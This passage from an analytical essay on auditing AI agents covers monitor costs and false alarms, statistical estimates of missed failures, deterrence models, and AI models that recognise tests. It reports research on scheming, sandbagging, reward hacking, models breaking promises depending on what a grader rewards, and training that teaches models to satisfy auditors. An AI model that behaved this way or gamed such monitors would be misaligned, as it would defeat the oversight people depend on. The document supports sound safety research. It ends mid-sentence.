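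Automated monitors also cost money to run. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring all external use of the model that involved tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost as significant but gives no figure.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that the company's monitor may flag legitimate activity and that developers generally can't resume a conversation it has stopped. A false alarm six hours into a task could waste much of that work. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of holding up each action. This avoids delay, but a harmful action may already be complete when the monitor stops the conversation.

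A flag has to come at the right time to be useful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* counts a flag as timely only if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the agent carries out the overall goal. On the kind of misuse where monitors caught 78% to 96% of harmful runs, the first flag was timely in only 14% to 50%. Most mistimed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

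People stop using checks that annoy them. OpenAI says it accepted a slightly lower detection rate in its automatic code reviewer to get fewer false alarms, because people bypass tools that are slow or noisy. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent started with permission checks switched off. If the invented company's lower threshold led users to switch off the monitor for a quarter of all actions, harmful and harmless alike, the monitor's detection rate would fall from 80% to 60%. The monitor would then catch no more failures than at the higher threshold, but the company would still pay for about seven times as many reviews.

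Reviewer fatigue can have the same effect. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% of them through.

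The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to data from real reviewers. But the direction of the effect is plausible, since Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. If the hypothetical company lowered its threshold without hiring anyone, each reviewer would have almost ten times as many cases. If fatigue then made reviewers recognize fewer than 75% of the real failures they reviewed, the company would catch fewer than 60 a day and would have done better to keep the higher threshold.

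*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When flags exceed that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. At six minutes per review, the invented company's 13 reviewers could handle at most 1,040 flags in an eight-hour day without breaks, so the higher threshold already leaves them no spare capacity.

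Checking also reduces people's privacy. The invented company's reviewers read about 10,000 harmless records a day at the lower threshold and about 1,000 at the higher one, and these may include medical details or private messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes monitors as a form of surveillance over users. Most of the benchmark's better monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which an agent refused a harmful request at the outset and did nothing wrong. In deployment, strangers might read those conversations even though no harm had followed.

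Keeping less data protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to correct. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that users can normally read what the monitor found and, in some cases, let the agent continue. When OpenAI has agreed to retain no data, it can't give a detailed explanation, and the user can't resume the chat. A hospital that chose this option to protect its patients would lose more work to each false alarm than a customer who let OpenAI keep data.

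## How can anyone tell whether the budget has been kept?

So far the invented company has known that its agents take 100 harmful actions a day and that 20 go undetected. A real company knows only how many failures it has caught. Its failure budget limits the ones it hasn't caught, and the first number is a poor guide to the second:

**failures caught = harmful actions × detection rate**

Suppose the company usually catches 80 failures a day, and one month the figure falls to 40. The agents may have improved and now take 50 harmful actions a day, of which 10 go undetected. Or they may still take 100 a day while the detection rate has halved to 40%, so that 60 go undetected. The company's records would look the same in both cases. ICAI didn't take the near-zero fraud reports in UK aid as good news for the same reason.

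A monitor can fail for a long time before anyone notices. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters), according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company revised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk because of the discovery. To find such a problem sooner, an overseer needs to estimate how much the monitor misses without relying on what it flags.

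### Auditing cleared actions again

The most direct method is to have people audit a random sample of the actions that the monitor cleared:

**undetected failures ≈ cleared actions × (failures found ÷ actions re-audited)**

In a 30-day month, the invented company's monitor clears about 29.7 million actions. If auditors re-examine 300,000 of them and find six failures, the estimate is 594 undetected failures for the month, or about 20 a day. But chance could easily have made the count three or ten instead of six. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 43 a day, so the company can't tell whether it has kept to a budget of 20. At $5 each, the audits cost $1.5 million, as much as the company spends on reviewing all its flags.

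Auditors can learn more for the same money by sampling more heavily where failures do the most harm. They then multiply each failure they find by the number of actions that each audited action represents. Suppose they check 1 in 20 of the cleared actions that touch live databases or customer records and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, which comes to about 44,000 audits a month. If they find two failures among the sensitive actions and one among the others, they estimate 2 × 20 = 40 serious failures and 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 minor ones. The estimate for minor failures is nearly useless, since finding one more would double it. The estimate for serious failures is also rough, but finding one more would add only 20.

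Auditors who know that the monitor has cleared every action they review will expect to find nothing and may stop looking carefully. Mixing in some actions that the monitor flagged, without labeling them, helps keep the auditors alert.

### Planting known test cases

An overseer can also plant harmful cases and count how many the checks catch. Airports do this with software that projects images of guns and knives onto X-rays of real bags. For AI agents, the planted cases can be staged records of misbehavior, which harm nobody. Two formulas turn the result into an estimate:

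**detection rate ≈ planted cases caught ÷ cases planted**

**undetected failures ≈ real failures caught × (1 − detection rate) ÷ detection rate**

If the invented company plants 200 cases and catches 160, its detection rate is about 80%. Since it also catches 80 real failures a day, it probably misses another 20 (80 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8). The 95% interval is about 14 to 28 a day, much narrower than the one from 300,000 re-audits. Planting cases is more efficient because every planted case is a failure, while nearly all re-audited actions are harmless.

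The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted failures resemble real ones. If the company catches 80% of the planted cases but only 40% of the real ones, its 80 catches a day mean it misses 120, six times its budget.

Detection rates differ widely between kinds of misbehavior. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, but only 71% to 81% of sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs below its ability. A company that caught 80 real failures a day would infer that it missed fewer than two if it assumed the 98% rate, and about 33 if it assumed the 71% rate. All the sandbagging cases were synthetic, so the rate for real ones could be even lower.

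OpenAI tests its internal monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Recorded incidents are more realistic, but they include only failures that somebody noticed, so a monitor can score perfectly while its miss rate remains unknown. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's latest monitor had scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. OpenAI still said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much its monitoring missed in real traffic.

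A single summary score can also hide the share of failures that a monitor misses, which is the number a failure budget needs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, multiplies the detection rate by the share of harmless cases that a monitor doesn't flag. Unlike F1, this score doesn't depend on the base rate. But a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate scores 0.79, and so does one with a 90% detection rate and a 12% false-alarm rate, although the second misses half as many failures.

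### Comparing two independent checks

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. This method, capture-recapture, also works for failures if two checks cover the same actions:

**total failures ≈ (found by check A × found by check B) ÷ found by both**

Suppose the invented company's monitor finds 80 failures in a day, its users report 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The company can estimate the total as 80 × 30 ÷ 24 = 100 without planting failures or re-auditing cleared actions. The two lists together contain 86 different failures, so the monitor and the users both missed about 14.

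The formula assumes that a failure the monitor misses is as likely to reach the users' list as one it catches. Two AI monitors will often violate this assumption, since Kim and colleagues found that even models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two monitors catches 80 of 100 harmful actions, and the second misses 12 of the 20 that the first missed. Both monitors then catch 72 of the same actions, so the formula gives a total of 80 × 80 ÷ 72, or about 89. Together the monitors caught 88, so the company concludes that only one failure escaped, when 12 did. If each monitor still caught 80 but they shared more misses, this estimate would be even lower, although more failures would have escaped.

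A useful second check should therefore work very differently from the first. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes one in which reasoning models search users' responses to an AI system for signs that it misbehaved. Users often notice a wrong result that looked fine in the agent's record, but they won't notice a leak of data to someone else. Neither check can count failures that leave no trace.

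Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how hard it is to make two searches independent. In mid-2026 the company looked for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Its first scan, of about 141,000 records, found three incidents but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much wider scan that followed. The first stage searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and an AI model then reviewed the 9.2 million records that stage flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

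Putting both scans into the formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, which implies that none were missed. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew about all four when it designed the second scan. The scan's breadth is better evidence. Its main weakness is that its first stage set aside about 472 million records without a closer look. Re-auditing a random sample of them would show how much the scan might have missed.

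### What a clean sample proves

Often a sample contains no failures at all. If a share *p* of all actions are failures, the chance that *n* randomly chosen actions are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the overseer needs a sample so large that this chance is at most 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p**

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

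The rule also assumes that reviewers judge every case correctly. If they recognize only a share *r* of the failures they see, the overseer needs about 3 ÷ (*p* × *r*) clean cases instead.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases, perfect reviewers | Clean cases if reviewers recognize 80% | Clean cases if reviewers recognize 50% | Cost with perfect reviewers, at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 74 | 119 | $295 |
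| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 187,000 | 300,000 | $750,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 3.7 million | 6.0 million | $15 million |

Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught failures at that rate, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 22,000 cases in which they found none. An overseer that doesn't know what share of failures its reviewers recognize can't work out which failure rates a clean sample rules out, so it should plant test cases among the re-audits too.

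Financial auditors have long used the same calculation. Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, auditors set a tolerable rate of deviation, which is the highest rate of lapses in a company's internal controls that they can accept. A lapse might be a payment that went out without a second signature. They then seek assurance that the actual rate is no higher. If the tolerable rate is 5%, an auditor who finds no lapses in 59 randomly chosen payments can be 95% confident that the actual rate is within it. An auditor who finds one lapse needs a sample of 93 for the same confidence.

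A tolerable deviation rate is similar to a failure budget, but auditors can usually work with rates of several percent. This is partly because a deviation such as a missing signature is only a lapse in a safeguard, and the payment itself may be proper. An undetected failure by an AI agent is already a harm. The invented company's budget of 20 failures a day among 990,000 cleared actions is a rate of about 1 in 50,000, roughly 2,500 times lower than a tolerable deviation rate of 1 in 20.

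A company also has to fail much less often than its budget allows to have a good chance of proving that it has kept the budget. If the invented company really had only 10 undetected failures a day, half its budget, a sample of 150,000 would still contain 1.5 failures on average, and would contain none only 22% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, the company would need a true failure rate of about 1/28 of the limit. A test that uses a larger sample and allows a few failures is fairer to the company but costs more.

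Finally, the formula assumes that cases are independent. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. A thousand records from one faulty setup are closer to one test than to a thousand. A standard correction is

**effective cases = n ÷ [1 + (c − 1) × ρ]**

where *c* is the number of actions in each session and ρ is the correlation between actions in the same session. With sessions of 1,000 actions and a correlation of only 0.01, three million clean actions are worth about 273,000 independent ones. They rule out a failure rate of 1 in 91,000, not 1 in a million.

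### Why testing can't show very low rates

Aircraft engineers reached the limits of this approach decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software whose failure could crash a plane. A typical target for such software is less than one failure in a billion hours. To show that the software meets this target, engineers would need, by the rule of three, three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

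Having several versions of a program vote on each output doesn't avoid the need for long tests. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and do so independently, they will almost never fail together. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers would have to show that the failures are independent, and joint failures are so rare that observing enough of them takes about as long as testing the whole system. The same problem arises when a company claims a tiny miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of several monitors.

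Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from what a reasonable observer should believe. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a system's failure rate, and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing, should estimate the chance of its running for another *s* hours as

**t ÷ (t + s)**

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. An observer can conclude sooner that the failure rate is very low only by starting out confident that the system is safe, and then most of the confidence comes from that assumption rather than the test.

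AI companies have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can accumulate test time easily. The invented company's agents take three million actions in three days, but the company lacks correct judgments of those actions. Auditing them at six minutes each would occupy about 150 people for a year, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. A budget for a catastrophic failure may require a rate far below 1 in a million per action, so paying for more auditors won't be enough.

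Some failures are obvious without a reviewer, so ordinary use can test for them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although METR found some of the supporting claims weak. The review relied partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident, though METR also had other evidence. That record alone would be weak evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, six weeks without an incident imply a 50% chance of six more and only about a 10% chance of a year without one. A dangerous model that was waiting for an opportunity would also have had a clean record.

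For very low failure rates, an overseer needs a reason beyond testing to believe that the failure can't happen. If an agent has no permission to touch the backups, the overseer doesn't need to estimate how often it would delete them, but still has to check that the permission system works. Safety engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as a long-term aim and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

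### Forecasting rare behavior

Researchers can estimate how likely a rare failure is before they observe one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for behavior such as helping with dangerous chemistry. A language model chooses its words at random from probabilities that researchers can read, so they can calculate, for example, that a certain query would produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts.

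The method has three steps:

1. Researchers take a sample of queries and estimate, for each one, the probability *q* that it produces the harmful behavior.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *q*). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises.
3. They extend the line to predict the riskiest query in a much larger set.

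Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the riskiest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the 100th riskiest has a 1 in a million chance. Asking each query once would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. But on this straight line, the logarithm of *q* halves each time queries become 100 times rarer. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have about a 3% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 10 million about an 18% chance. So a model that looked safe in the test would probably cause harm soon after release.

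Jones and colleagues forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. In tests of dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is impressive for events that ordinary tests would miss. It is accurate enough to show a developer that a release is unsafe, but not to distinguish 20 undetected failures a day at a company from 60.

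The forecasts also assume that real queries resemble the test queries and that the straight line continues. The first assumption can fail if users search for weaknesses, the model gets a new tool, or people start using it differently. Researchers must also know which behavior to look for. The method predicts only how often a model will misbehave, so an overseer still has to estimate how often the monitor would miss the misbehavior.

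### When a model recognizes a test

Every test on staged tasks assumes that a model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. In 2025 OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research tested models for scheming, or secretly pursuing aims the developer didn't intend. They found signs that models knew they were being tested, which The Decoder reported as a reason to doubt the results. A new training method had reduced covert actions by up to 30 times, according to *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*, but some of that improvement could have come from models behaving better because they noticed the test.

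*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of a test than when it didn't. That is a serious problem for measurement, although the study doesn't show how large the effect is for newer models or for everyday mistakes, which an agent has no reason to make only in real use.

If a model recognizes a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the rest provide any evidence. The rule of three becomes

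**n ≈ 3 ÷ [p × (1 − a)]**

If the agent recognizes 80% of the tests, 2,995 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 1 in 200, instead of above 1 in 1,000. If it recognizes all of them, no number of clean tests can rule out any failure rate. Among the limitations of its case on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. Re-audits of real work largely avoid the problem, because nothing in the work is staged. Planted records also avoid it, because they test only the monitor and the reviewers, but they provide no evidence about how often the agent misbehaves.

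### What is known about real oversight

Anthropic's report, which covers February to July 2026, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

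Their agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That is a reasonable basis for a judgment about one summer, but it weakens with each more capable model. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The falling number of caught failures presents the same difficulty, because evidence that would look the same whether the risk was low or high can't show that it is low.

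Anthropic's internal report included some examples, omitted from the public version, that gave the reviewers a worse impression of its monitoring than the public evidence did. Outsiders who see only the published figures may therefore be too optimistic. The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

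OpenAI has published more about what it monitors than about how much its monitoring misses. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that outside testing in the summer of 2026 found gaps in the coverage of the company's internal monitoring. By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also audits samples of its current internal traffic and has people attack the monitoring system to find weaknesses.

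Wider coverage removes one source of undetected failures. Of these measures, the audits of current traffic come closest to a re-audit. To calculate a bound on undetected failures from those audits, an outsider would need to know how many cleared records the auditors examined, how OpenAI chose those records, how many failures the auditors found, and how many planted failures the same auditors recognized.

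## What changes when an agent reacts to being audited?

So far, the invented company's agents have taken 100 harmful actions a day no matter how many audits people carried out. That assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes, since an agent that misreads an instruction will do so whether or not anyone audits it. It may be wrong for an agent that considers the chance of an audit, as a person filling in a tax return can. More audits could then reduce the number of harmful actions, and fewer could increase it.

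### When cheating stops paying

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they stand to gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Suppose an agent gains *g* if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses *P* if auditors catch it, which happens with probability *q*. On average, cheating earns (1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *P*, so it stops paying once

**q > g ÷ (g + P)**

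If *g* is 1 and *P* is 9, auditors have to catch more than 10% of cheating to deter it. If the penalty rises to 99, catching just over 1% is enough. Severe penalties can therefore replace many audits.

Ratto and Vergé (2002), in *Optimal Audit Policy and Heterogenous Agents*, point out that the formula needs only a small change when audits sometimes fail. The chance of getting caught is the chance of an audit times the chance that the audit succeeds. In the example, auditors who recognize 80% of the cheating they examine have to audit 12.5% of cases instead of 10%, and auditors who recognize half have to audit 20%. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and auditors who recognized cheating at that rate would have to audit about 74% of cases. If auditors recognized less than 10% of cheating, even auditing every case wouldn't deter anyone.

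False alarms weaken deterrence too, because an agent that may be punished even when honest has less to lose by cheating. If auditors recognize 80% of the cheating they examine but also punish 10% of the honest cases, the audit rate needed to deter cheating rises from 12.5% to about 14%.

Deterrence can be partial. In Ratto and Vergé's model, offenders dislike risk and choose how much to steal. If the fine is nine times the sum stolen, offenders who face a 5% chance of detection steal less than a third as much as those who face a 1% chance.

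Ratto and Vergé also consider an auditor who faces two groups, one of which is easier to deter because it has to pay a fixed cost to cheat. With a very small budget, the auditor should audit both groups equally. With a larger budget, the auditor should usually deter the group with the fixed cost completely and spend the rest on the other, even if the people with the best opportunities to cheat then face fewer audits. The model treats every stolen dollar alike, so this advice may not suit a company in which some agents can do far more damage than others.

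### Why some cheating survives

An auditor who expects no cheating has no reason to pay for audits. But if the auditor stops, agents gain by cheating, which makes audits worthwhile again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), both sides act at random.

In that equilibrium, the auditor audits just often enough to leave the agent indifferent between cheating and honesty, which is the *g* ÷ (*g* + *P*) from before. The agent cheats just often enough to leave the auditor indifferent between auditing and saving the money:

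**share of actions that are harmful = cost of an audit ÷ harm that a catch prevents**

At $5 per audit and $5,000 per failure, that is 1 in 1,000. Suppose an agent could cheat on any of the invented company's 1,000,000 daily actions, and an audit always detects cheating in the action it checks. The results then depend heavily on whether the company can commit to its audit rate in advance.

| | Harmful actions per day | Audits per day | Undetected failures per day | Cost of audits and harm per day |
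|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, penalty of 9 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 900 | $5 million |
| No commitment, penalty of 99 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 990 | $5 million |
| Commitment, penalty of 9 | 0 | just over 100,000 | 0 | about $500,000 |
| Commitment, penalty of 99 | 0 | just over 10,000 | 0 | about $50,000 |

With a penalty of 9, the company performs almost the same number of audits with or without commitment, but commitment removes all the cheating. Without commitment, a harsher penalty doesn't reduce cheating. It only allows the company to audit less, so slightly more failures go undetected. Ratto and Vergé likewise conclude that if the auditor can't commit, neither of their two groups stays honest in any equilibrium.

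This commitment is hard to keep because a company that deters all cheating pays for 100,000 audits a day that find nothing, and eventually a manager will propose cutting them. Ratto and Vergé suggest that an agency keeps auditing to protect its reputation with future offenders. An AI company could also publish its audit rate and give the auditors a budget that managers can't cut after a quarter in which the audits find nothing.

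Publishing the audit rate is safer than publishing the rule that selects cases. Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner (2016), in *The Impact of Auditing Strategies on Insurers' Profitability*, model an insurer that audits claims within a range of sizes. They assume that claimants don't know the exact range, and concede that the audits would be useless otherwise. If the insurer selects claims at random, the audits work even when everyone knows the rate.

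The auditor also has to benefit from honesty. In the insurance model, when audits are cheap, the insurer earns more with some fraud than with none, because it pays nothing on a claim it finds to be exaggerated, even for the genuine loss. A company that paid its auditors for each failure they caught would give them a similar reason to prefer failures.

### How a small budget can lead everyone to lie

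In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) work out the best audit policy when the people being audited respond to it. Their "agents" are people who claim benefits or credit, not AI systems.

In the model, an agency sorts claimants into categories, and higher categories receive larger payments. Each claimant knows the true category and can report a different one. The agency commits in advance to a probability of auditing each reported category. An audit always exposes a false report, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. Falsely claiming a category is therefore worth

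**payment − chance of an audit × penalty**

This value doesn't depend on a liar's true category, so all liars claim the category where it is highest. Claimants who would receive more than this highest value by telling the truth are honest, and those who would receive less lie. The agency can reduce lying by making the most attractive false claim less valuable.

Das and colleagues' simplest example has two equal-sized groups of claimants, one entitled to a payment of 1 and the other to 2. The penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. Someone entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4*p* on average by lying, where *p* is the chance of an audit, so honesty pays better once *p* is above 25%. At exactly 25%, these claimants do equally well either way, but the agency's payoff is 0.25 if they all lie and 1.875 if they all tell the truth.

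The researchers assume that claimants always settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. The agency should therefore audit slightly more than 25% of the higher claims, because at exactly 25% it would be relying on claimants' goodwill and could lose most of its payoff. This assumption is pessimistic about benefit claimants, who mostly don't coordinate against the agency, but it suits an overseer who wants a guarantee.

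The most important result for oversight concerns an agency that can afford only a fixed number of audits. Everyone claiming the top category is an equilibrium under any audit policy if the budget is at or below

**number of claimants × (top payment − next payment) ÷ penalty for falsely claiming the top payment**

In the example, this is enough audits for 25% of claimants, because each additional liar makes lying safer for the others. If the agency can audit only 20% of claimants, the same budget can support complete honesty or universal lying. When everyone is honest, only half of them claim the higher payment, so the agency can audit 40% of those claims, which is more than enough to deter lying. When everyone claims the higher payment, each claim has only a 20% chance of an audit, so lying pays.

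If the agency can audit more than 25% of claimants, it can rule out universal lying by promising to audit more when more people claim the higher payment. Once everyone is honest, it has to audit only about a quarter of the higher claims, or 12.5% of all claimants. Half of its capacity then goes unused, but if the agency cut that half, mass lying would again be possible.

The hypothetical company's 13 reviewers already work at full capacity, so if many of its agents misbehaved at once, each harmful action would be less likely to be reviewed. Copies of one model may also be more likely to make the same choice than strangers claiming benefits are, which would make the equilibrium where everyone cheats a more realistic danger.

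In simulations by Das and colleagues, when most people already belong in the top category, the best policy lets the others falsely claim it too, because enforcing honesty would cost too much. A policy that maximizes the welfare of everyone involved also tolerates more false reports than one that maximizes the agency's payoff. Tolerating some failures can therefore make sense even if people react to audits.

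The model assumes that auditors never miss a lie and that the agency knows exactly what liars gain and what they lose when penalized. Both assumptions are hard to satisfy for AI. The paper leaves imperfect audits to future work.

### What counts as a penalty for an AI model?

Deterrence is simplest in cases of misuse, because a person chooses to misuse the agent. A developer can close the account of someone who uses an agent to attack a network, and the police may prosecute. But in a prompt injection, penalizing the agent or its user doesn't affect the outsider who planted the instructions.

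The company could restrict a misaligned agent's permissions, retrain it or withdraw it from use. These are penalties only if the agent expects them and they interfere with something it is trying to achieve. An agent that cares only about finishing today's task loses nothing if it is retrained next month. An agent with longer-term aims might have a lot to lose, but also a lot to gain. Nobody knows *g* or *P* for such an agent, so a company can't calculate the audit rate that would deter it.

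These measures can work even if they don't deter agents. A restriction makes some harmful actions impossible, and withdrawal removes agents that behave badly, whether or not they expected it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this as a form of natural selection, in which the company keeps or discards copies of an agent according to their actions, so that over time the remaining agents are those whose behavior the company rewarded.

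Retraining changes the agent's behavior directly. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) contrast it with the usual remedy in economics, a contract that pays an agent for doing what the employer wants. In their model, an employer trains an agent in some situations and hopes that the agent's preferences shift enough to improve its behavior in the rest. The best training usually overcorrects in the situations it covers. But an employer who makes more pessimistic assumptions about how the preferences will shift may do better to undercorrect or not to train at all. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how any particular AI model would respond.

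Some experiments suggest that models respond to what they believe an overseer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed those preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

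| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and count a monitor in everyday use as a kind of grader. They also cite an Anthropic report of a model that considered how suspicious its answer would look to anyone who checked it.

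vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. Reward-seeking may depend on the model or on how its developer trained it.

Even a strong effect would be only partial evidence for deterrence, because Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed the grader wanted, not how likely they thought an audit was. They also warn that if a model behaves well only to satisfy a grader, nothing holds it to that behavior when no grader is present. Deterrence would then last only while the model believed someone might be checking.

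### One detection can protect every copy

When an auditor catches an AI agent misbehaving, the same flaw probably exists in every copy of the model, so fixing it can prevent many later failures. By comparison, GiveDirectly usually stops one theft when it catches an imposter.

Suppose one undiscovered flaw causes ten of the invented company's 100 daily failures. A random audit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching one of those ten. If the catch prevented only that one failure, the audit would be worth 5 cents. But if the company can fix the flaw in all copies, and would otherwise have used the model for another 90 days, the catch prevents about 900 failures. The audit is then worth $45, nine times what it costs.

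Random audits looked like poor value in the earlier comparison because it counted only the failures they caught directly. If the company fixes what it finds, the audits pay for themselves on this flaw alone until about ten days before it replaces the model. It should therefore do more random auditing soon after a release, when a fix has more time to prevent failures. These savings depend on someone tracing the failure to its cause and on the fix working. A company that only reverses the harmful action and closes the case gets just the 5 cents from the earlier comparison.

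Shared flaws may also strengthen deterrence. If the company audits 1 action in 1,000, an agent that cheats once has a 0.1% chance of getting caught. If 1,000 copies each cheat once, auditors have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. Suppose the company penalizes every copy after one detection, and all the copies care about that outcome. In the example with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, auditing about 1 action in 9,500 would then deter the whole group, compared with 1 in 10 for a single agent. *Alignment by Socialization* similarly finds that having many copies doesn't spread the risk of being discarded when they all face the same situation.

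This extra protection depends on widespread misbehavior. If only one copy cheats, and only once, the chance of catching it is still 0.1%.

### When training teaches a model to satisfy its auditors

Developers can try to fix a flaw by training the model on the failures that auditors found. This may teach the model to stop causing harm, or only to avoid what auditors recognize as harm. Højmark and colleagues explain that developers can't easily tell which has happened, because a model that follows the developer's intentions and one that seeks the grader's approval act identically as long as the grader rewards the right behavior. Training therefore can't penalize the approval-seeking model.

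Training can also strengthen habits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology to describe this. For any trait visible in a model's output,

**change in the trait = covariance between the training boost and the trait**

If training tends to raise the probability of outputs with a certain trait more than that of other outputs, the trait spreads, even if the reward doesn't explicitly target it. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints attached and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Rewarding an agent for passing audits could similarly teach it to look harmless to the auditor.

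Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, begins to measure the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning and introduces a mathematical framework to explain them. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. If the prediction is right, adding more kinds of audit to training could make a model better at satisfying auditors in general.

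For the invented company, this could ruin the estimates on which its failure budget depends. Suppose the company trains its model on the 80 failures a day that its monitor catches, and the training removes exactly the kinds of failure that the monitor recognizes. The other 20 continue. The monitor now catches nothing, although it still catches 80% of planted test cases, because those resemble the old failures. The formula for planted cases gives

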